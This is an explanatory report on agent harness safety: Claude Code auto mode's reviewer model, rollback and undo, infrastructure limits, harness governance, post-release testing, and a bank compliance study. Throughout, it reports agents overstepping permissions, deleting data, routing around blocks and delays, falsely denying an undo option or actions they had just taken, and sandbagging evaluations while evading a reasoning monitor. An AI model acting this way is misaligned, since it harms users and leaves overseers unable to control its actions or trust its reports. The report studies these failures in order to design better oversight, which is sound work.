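Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. In the first, the harness runs file reads, searches and anything the user's own rules allow without review, but it drops rules broad enough to let the agent run any program. In the second, it allows edits inside the project folder, since the user can inspect and reverse them later. The second model reviews all other actions.

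The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons carefully. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try another approach, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user.

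The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps text planted in tool results away from the reviewer. It also means the reviewer couldn't tell that the refund was a mistake. If the owner had written "refund Maria's duplicate payment", the call would match the request, and the reviewer wouldn't see the payment records that raise doubts. If the owner had written only "sort out Maria's payment", the reviewer might well block the refund as unauthorised.

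Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it sometimes wrongly treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers had rejected only 6 of the 116 it let through, so asking a typical user to approve those commands as well would have caught very little more, though a careful expert might have caught much more. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked auto mode's reviewer with synthetic cases. The reviewer's miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context about the environment, such as whether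 a code repository is public.

Evidence from ordinary use also favors auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in skill or type of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

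### Dry runs and undo

A dry run shows what an action would change before the change takes effect. In Railway, for example, users can review a list of staged changes and drop some before deploying the rest. A dry run of Maria's refund could show how her account would look afterwards, with invoice 1043 paid and invoice 1044 overdue. The owner might then ask her about the second invoice, which the bare prompt would have given them no reason to do.

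The effects of a shell command are harder to predict. In the harness used in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the command can run before the approver decides. If the approver blocks it, the harness rolls back the changes and gives the agent the reason. Rollback, like restoring a snapshot, can't undo a payment or recall an email, so those actions have to wait for the decision.

An undo option, by contrast, helps even after everyone has approved the mistake. The studio could hold every refund for two days before the money leaves, which might give a reminder about invoice 1044 time to reveal the error, but clients would wait longer for correct refunds. The delay also has to cover every route to the same action. At PocketOS, the agent used an older route that skipped the 48-hour delay. Users also need to learn about the undo option from a source other than the agent. In Lemkin's case, the agent denied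 that one existed.

If the agent emails one client's records to another, the studio can't undo the disclosure. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* suggests sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much harm they could do. The studio could then reserve its approvals for actions that could do serious harm and can't be reversed.

### Limits outside the model

Replit's agent had received eleven warnings and the PocketOS agent had been given written safety rules, but both still caused damage. A model weighs an instruction against everything else in its context, and compaction may remove the instruction altogether. The Red Hat engineer Shaket (2026) argues in *Agent harness engineering* that capabilities will keep moving from the harness into the model, while permissions, sandboxing and policy must stay in infrastructure that enforces them. For example, a payment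 service that rejects refunds above $500 does so regardless of what the agent has read or concluded.

The usual objection to rigid rules is that they block useful work, and users then turn them off. In tests of a system called *Parallax* (2026), the default settings blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, while the strictest settings blocked 18. The defences against prompt injection described earlier also varied, lowering task completion by anywhere from a few points to about 25. Developers can use Boundary-Bench, introduced in *Permission Denied* (2026), to measure how much their own rules hinder an agent. It runs an existing coding benchmark under operating-system limits on network, files and privileges, and compares the agent's success with an unrestricted run.

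Practitioners also complain about overreach that rigid rules miss. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, several described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do. Folder limits don't prevent unrequested edits inside the permitted folder. A blocked agent may also look for another route. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it.

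These objections support using both kinds of limit. A fixed rule suits the few actions that nobody wants an agent to take alone, such as deleting live data or moving large sums, because it will rarely block something the user wants. A reviewing model can handle the many cases that depend on what the user meant, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic has moved in this direction by making auto mode always deny certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

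### Identities, logs and the case for governing the harness

A studio can set its own permissions, but some protections need other companies to take part. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents themselves that would link an agent's actions to the person or company responsible for it, and help others detect and reverse harmful actions.

In the PocketOS case, Railway's interface received a valid token and handled the agent's request like one from a person or an automated deployment job. If the request had identified its sender as an agent, Railway could have required the account's owner to confirm it. But the agent was using a token made for another purpose, so the request would have carried that token's identity even if the agent had been given its own. Agent identities will therefore do little unless developers also keep general-purpose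 credentials out of the agent's reach.

An activity log helps people work out afterwards what happened and who approved it. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu recommends that organisations keep the full sequence of model responses, tool calls and results. They should also keep the summaries that compaction produces, or nobody could explain months later why an agent reached a decision. These logs would contain the same private data as the agent's context, so they need rules on retention and redaction.

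Liu proposes testing reversibility by stopping an agent midway. The agent should then remember the steps it has taken, avoid repeating destructive actions, and wait for fresh approval before continuing. Liu also wants limits on delegation, so that an agent can't gain access by handing work to another agent with broader credentials.

In the policy half of the report, which presents Liu's own views and not UN policy, Liu asks governments to regulate the harness separately. Most existing instruments cover models, or systems that combine a model with an application. An organisation that has approved a model may therefore have accepted, without noticing, whatever tools and permissions come with it. Liu proposes separate approval for the model, the harness configuration and the application. The studio's switch from drafting emails to sending them would then need a new decision even though the model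 stayed the same. Checks would vary with risk, so an agent that only reads internal documents would face lighter ones than an agent that can change public records.

Liu also asks public bodies buying an agent to consider how easily they can inspect, interrupt and replace it, as well as its benchmark scores. Poorer institutions may have to rent harnesses they can't examine, so Liu calls for open reference designs and shared test environments. Liu doesn't test these recommendations, and the strength of the evidence for them varies. Narrow credentials and reversible actions would have prevented or limited the damage at PocketOS. The evidence is weaker for requiring explicit human approval of high-impact actions, since Anthropic's testers approved about six in seven clearly dangerous commands.

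## Safety testing when a model's tools can change after release

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, using tools that the testers choose. Customers then connect it to mailboxes, payment services and MCP servers that the testers never saw. The test results still apply to the model, but they may not show what an agent built on it can do with those new tools or how it will behave.

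A model's tools can change within a month of its safety report. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that model's safety tests, on 3 September. On 29 September it launched dots, its personal agents, on the same model and added an appendix about them to the card. OpenAI could do this because it controls both the model and the harness, but nobody writes an appendix when the studio's owner connects a refund tool to an agent.

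### Improving a model after training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave an early account of the problem. They reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, including tools, better prompts, agent harnesses and small amounts of extra training. To compare them, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to reach the same score:

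compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A technique's gain is the computing power that a model without it would need in training to match the improved score, divided by the computing power used to train the model that uses it. Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain was more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computing power as its original training.

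Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that the researchers whose results they used may have chosen tests that favored the techniques. The measure also doesn't work for many agents, because no amount of training lets a model without tools open a web page.

Researchers have since measured the effect directly by comparing task success while keeping the model unchanged. They found that skills and code mode can improve success much more than switching between competent harnesses. Davidson and colleagues expected larger models to benefit more from such techniques, but tool search later helped Claude Opus 4.5 less than the weaker Opus 4. They were probably right that gains shrink when developers combine techniques, as happened with Lin and colleagues' self-tuned harness.

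### Elicitation

Elicitation means trying to find the most a model can do by giving it good tools, a good harness and enough time. Without it, testers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak set-up. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing dangerous abilities with the best techniques available and treating the result as a lower bound.

In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, the model received a browser's source code, debugging tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are further agents that work on parts of a job. Human experts supervised but couldn't offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

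Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63.3%, or 90.0% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Only the second score was above the 80% threshold. For some other tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model.

Safety testing relies on the model trying to do well. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the result isn't evidence that it deliberately underperforms in ordinary tests, but OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model doing so.

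Stronger tools also make the tests more dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face in July began in a security evaluation, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

### Tools and safety margins in developers' frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, called High and Critical, and requires stronger safeguards at each. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI says that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The rating therefore already accounts for tools that a given user may not have. The system card calls its test results "a lower bound" and says that different harnesses, among other things, could reveal greater abilities.

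A score that is only a lower bound is most worrying when it falls just short of a threshold. Astra scored below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical biological ability. It came closest on a test about designing viral shells, where it scored 0.528 and the threshold was 0.600. Astra is much stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 0.529, but it did no better on this task. That makes it less likely that a somewhat better harness would close the gap, though a specialised tool still might.

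Anthropic has built safety margins into both its tests and its safeguards. In 2023, according to Davidson and colleagues, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks, which made the test trigger early. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic describes a "wider safety margin" in Fable 5.1's safeguards, which it chose because the model had become better at hacking.

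Early triggers help if later users have better tools than the testers had. Stricter safeguards also apply to requests from untested harnesses, because the filters examine the requests themselves. But a harness can split a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI's card includes this threat, in which users combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

For dots, OpenAI kept the model's biological and cyber ratings and repeated many of its behavioural tests. In simulated office work chosen to provoke problems, severe misbehaviour occurred in 0.84% of cases, slightly less often than with Codex. OpenAI also sent dots 50,000 simulated emails, including 16,600 attacks, none of which succeeded.

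In a new test, an agent worked through long sequences of jobs while its permissions changed. With five jobs between the first and the last, the agent overstepped its permissions in 8.6% of runs. With ten, it did so in 19.7%. None of the violations was severe, and typical ones involved carrying information from one job to another or editing a shared document. Testing the model on one job per session would have missed the problem, so the new harness needed its own tests of behaviour.

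OpenAI could more easily justify keeping the old ability ratings. Cybersecurity was already rated Critical, the highest level, so a new test couldn't have raised it. To keep the biology rating, OpenAI had to assume that a cloud computer and more persistence add little to the Python environment, web search and specialist software that its testers had supplied.

### One bank assistant in five harnesses

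In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested how changing the harness affects an agent's obedience to rules. Four open-weight models worked as customer service agents in a simulated bank with 19 tools. The bank's manual had rules based on EU law, such as a customer's right to withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days. Huyut pre-registered the study and changed the tasks once, after they proved too easy in a pilot.

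Each combination of model and harness handled the same 156 cases. A program checked the actions the agent took and the messages it sent. A case counted as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

In the pipeline harness, the bank's software ran all the lookups and the model made one structured decision. The tool loop let the model look things up itself, with the whole manual in its context. The other three harnesses each changed one thing about the tool loop. One replaced the manual with a search tool, one added 80 harmless entries of customer history, and one had a second copy of the model approve each message and each action that changed something.

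| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 88.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| Tool loop | 84.6% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| Manual by search | 89.7% | 87.8% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Long customer history | 85.9% | 87.8% | 88.5% | 91.7% |
| Reviewer | 92.9% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 92.3% |

Qwen was the most compliant model with a reviewer, at 93.6%, and the least compliant when it had to search for the manual, at 82.1%, a difference of 18 cases. Its first place is uncertain because it beat DeepSeek V4 Flash by only one case, but its last place is firmer because it finished nine cases behind the next model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's compliance hardly changed.

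Huyut warns against reading too much into the rankings. The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap, and the test of whether harnesses affect models differently gave p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Most of the rules were also so easy that a harness could make little difference. The models were of moderate size and ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger models may vary less.

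Some failures didn't depend on the harness. Agents often miscounted the days since a customer had signed an agreement, and success on the withdrawal rule stayed between 67% and 71% with all five harnesses. The reviewer didn't help, probably because it made the same mistake as the agent. Huyut suggests that ordinary code in the harness should do the date arithmetic.

The study also found a weakness in tests that check only the conversation. In 26% of the violations, the agent denied an action it had just taken. In a typical case, it processed a late withdrawal and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. A reviewer with only the transcript would have recorded a correct refusal. The scripted customer's follow-up assumed a refusal, which may have encouraged such replies, so the true rate is uncertain.

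### Small averages and large exceptions

Averaged over the four models, the harnesses in Huyut's study differed by less than five points. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found the same pattern in a larger study with stronger models. Gringras ran six leading models on four question-answering tests of safety, both directly and in three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. The choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in the results, and the choice of test explained 15.1%. Two of the harnesses, a ReAct loop and a team of agents, were within two points of the direct results on average.

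The third, called map-reduce, split each question among several workers and combined their answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points. On questions that tested whether models flatter the user, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Part of this effect comes from how the tests measure safety. The map-reduce harness usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing a question to the workers, and Gringras found that removing the options shifts scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests even without such a harness. A harness can therefore change a safety score without changing how safe the model is. These tests also involved no actions, so they are weaker evidence about agents than the bank study. Still, a small average effect does not mean the effect will be small for a company that uses one model in one harness.

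### When an old test still counts

Some researchers and developers hold that an agent's performance depends mainly on the model's own ability, so one test with a competent harness is enough. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that success rises steeply when a model gets its first few tools, such as a shell and a way to edit files, and then levels off. If testers use a harness that has already reached the level part of the curve, later improvements to it should add little, and a modest margin would cover them. The study didn't measure this curve and presents it as a hypothesis, but the small differences between finished harnesses are consistent with it.

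The opposing view is that every large change to an agent's tools creates a new system that needs a new test. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) supports this view with a proof that an agent with two sets of capabilities may reach a forbidden outcome that neither set allows by itself, as with the harmful tool combinations described earlier.

The proof also suggests a safeguard that takes less work than a full retest. Every unsafe combination of tools contains a minimal unsafe set, and there are finitely many of these sets. A developer could list them once and check each new tool against the list. Someone would first have to define the forbidden outcomes and describe what each tool can do, which is hard for a tool as general as a shell.

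Which view is right depends on what has changed. Pure gains in efficiency, such as better caching, favour the view that one good test is enough, because they don't change what the agent can do. But a change that seems to affect only efficiency may have other effects. Moving the bank's manual from the context to a search tool saves tokens, but Qwen then got 12 more cases wrong than in the ordinary tool loop. That difference alone could be chance, but across all four models, violations were more common when the search missed the relevant rule (17.1%) than when it found it (10.3%).

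New know-how can reveal abilities that safety testing missed. In SkillsBench, no agent passed the hedge-fund task without an expert-written skill, so a tester with an excellent harness but no such skill would have concluded that the models lacked the ability. Testers can reduce this risk by having specialists write skills for dangerous tasks. The result could still become outdated if someone outside finds a better method, which is a good reason to keep a safety margin.

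Gaining new access is the strongest reason to retest an agent. The studio's agent doesn't become a better writer once it can send email, so its ability ratings can stand, but tests of rule-following and prompt injection need repeating with the new tool. Sometimes new access also directly gives an agent a dangerous ability, as in Davidson and colleagues' example of connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals. In such cases the ability tests need repeating too.

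A developer can't test every combination of model and tools its customers might build, so customers have to do some of the testing. A bank could run 156 test cases on its own assistant before changing the harness. A design studio probably couldn't, and would depend on a supplier that had tested a similar setup.

### The Harness Card

To find out whether a supplier's test covers their agent, customers need to know what harness the supplier used. Zhang and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a Harness Card, a short form with seven parts:

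| Part | Examples of what it discloses |
|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits |
| Tool | List of tools, how the model selects them, format of errors |
| Context | Size limit, compaction, retrieval, lasting memory |
| Scheduling | Retries, stopping rule, delegation, rollback |
| Observability | Logs, and whether anyone can audit a failure afterwards |
| Verification | Tests, self-checks, detection of repeated actions |
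| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, points that need human approval |

They designed the card for comparing benchmark scores, and their own experiment shows its value. The main text says the full harness adds features such as self-checks and rollback. Only the detailed specification in the appendix shows that the harness also changed the model's permissions, replacing permissive tool access with a list of approved tools.

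The same card would be useful for safety. If a system card included one, a company could fill in a second for its own agent and compare the two line by line. A difference in the context part would suggest repeating tests of rule-following, and a difference in network access or permissions would suggest repeating tests of attacks and harmful actions. For safety, the card would also need to state what each credential can reach and which actions are irreversible. It would need a date too, because the operator of a connected MCP server can change its tools at any time.

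Huyut notes that in April 2026 US regulators revised their guidance to banks on validating models but excluded generative and agentic AI. Huyut recommends that banks validate the model and harness together, and check the log of actions as well as the conversation.

### Additions to open-weight models

A developer that runs its own model can monitor how customers use it, because every request from an outside harness passes through the developer's servers, usually with the tool definitions included. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this monitoring could reduce the need for wide safety margins, since the developer can limit or cut off a risky use when it appears. OpenAI now checks all outside use of Astra that involves tools for signs that the model is acting against its instructions.

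Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the developer receives no requests to monitor. For example, Huyut chose the four models in the bank study because a European or Turkish bank can run them on its own premises without customer data leaving the building. The models' developers wouldn't learn which tools such a bank had connected or whether it had removed a safeguard.

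Users can also change the model itself with further training, which cost less than 1% as much as the original training in most of the cases that Davidson and colleagues reviewed. A regulator that watches for very large training runs would not notice such small ones. The developer also cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so any safety margin has to be in place before release.

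Open weights make independent testing easier. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, ran all 3,120 conversations without needing a developer's cooperation, and published the manual, the harness code and a record of every action the agents took.
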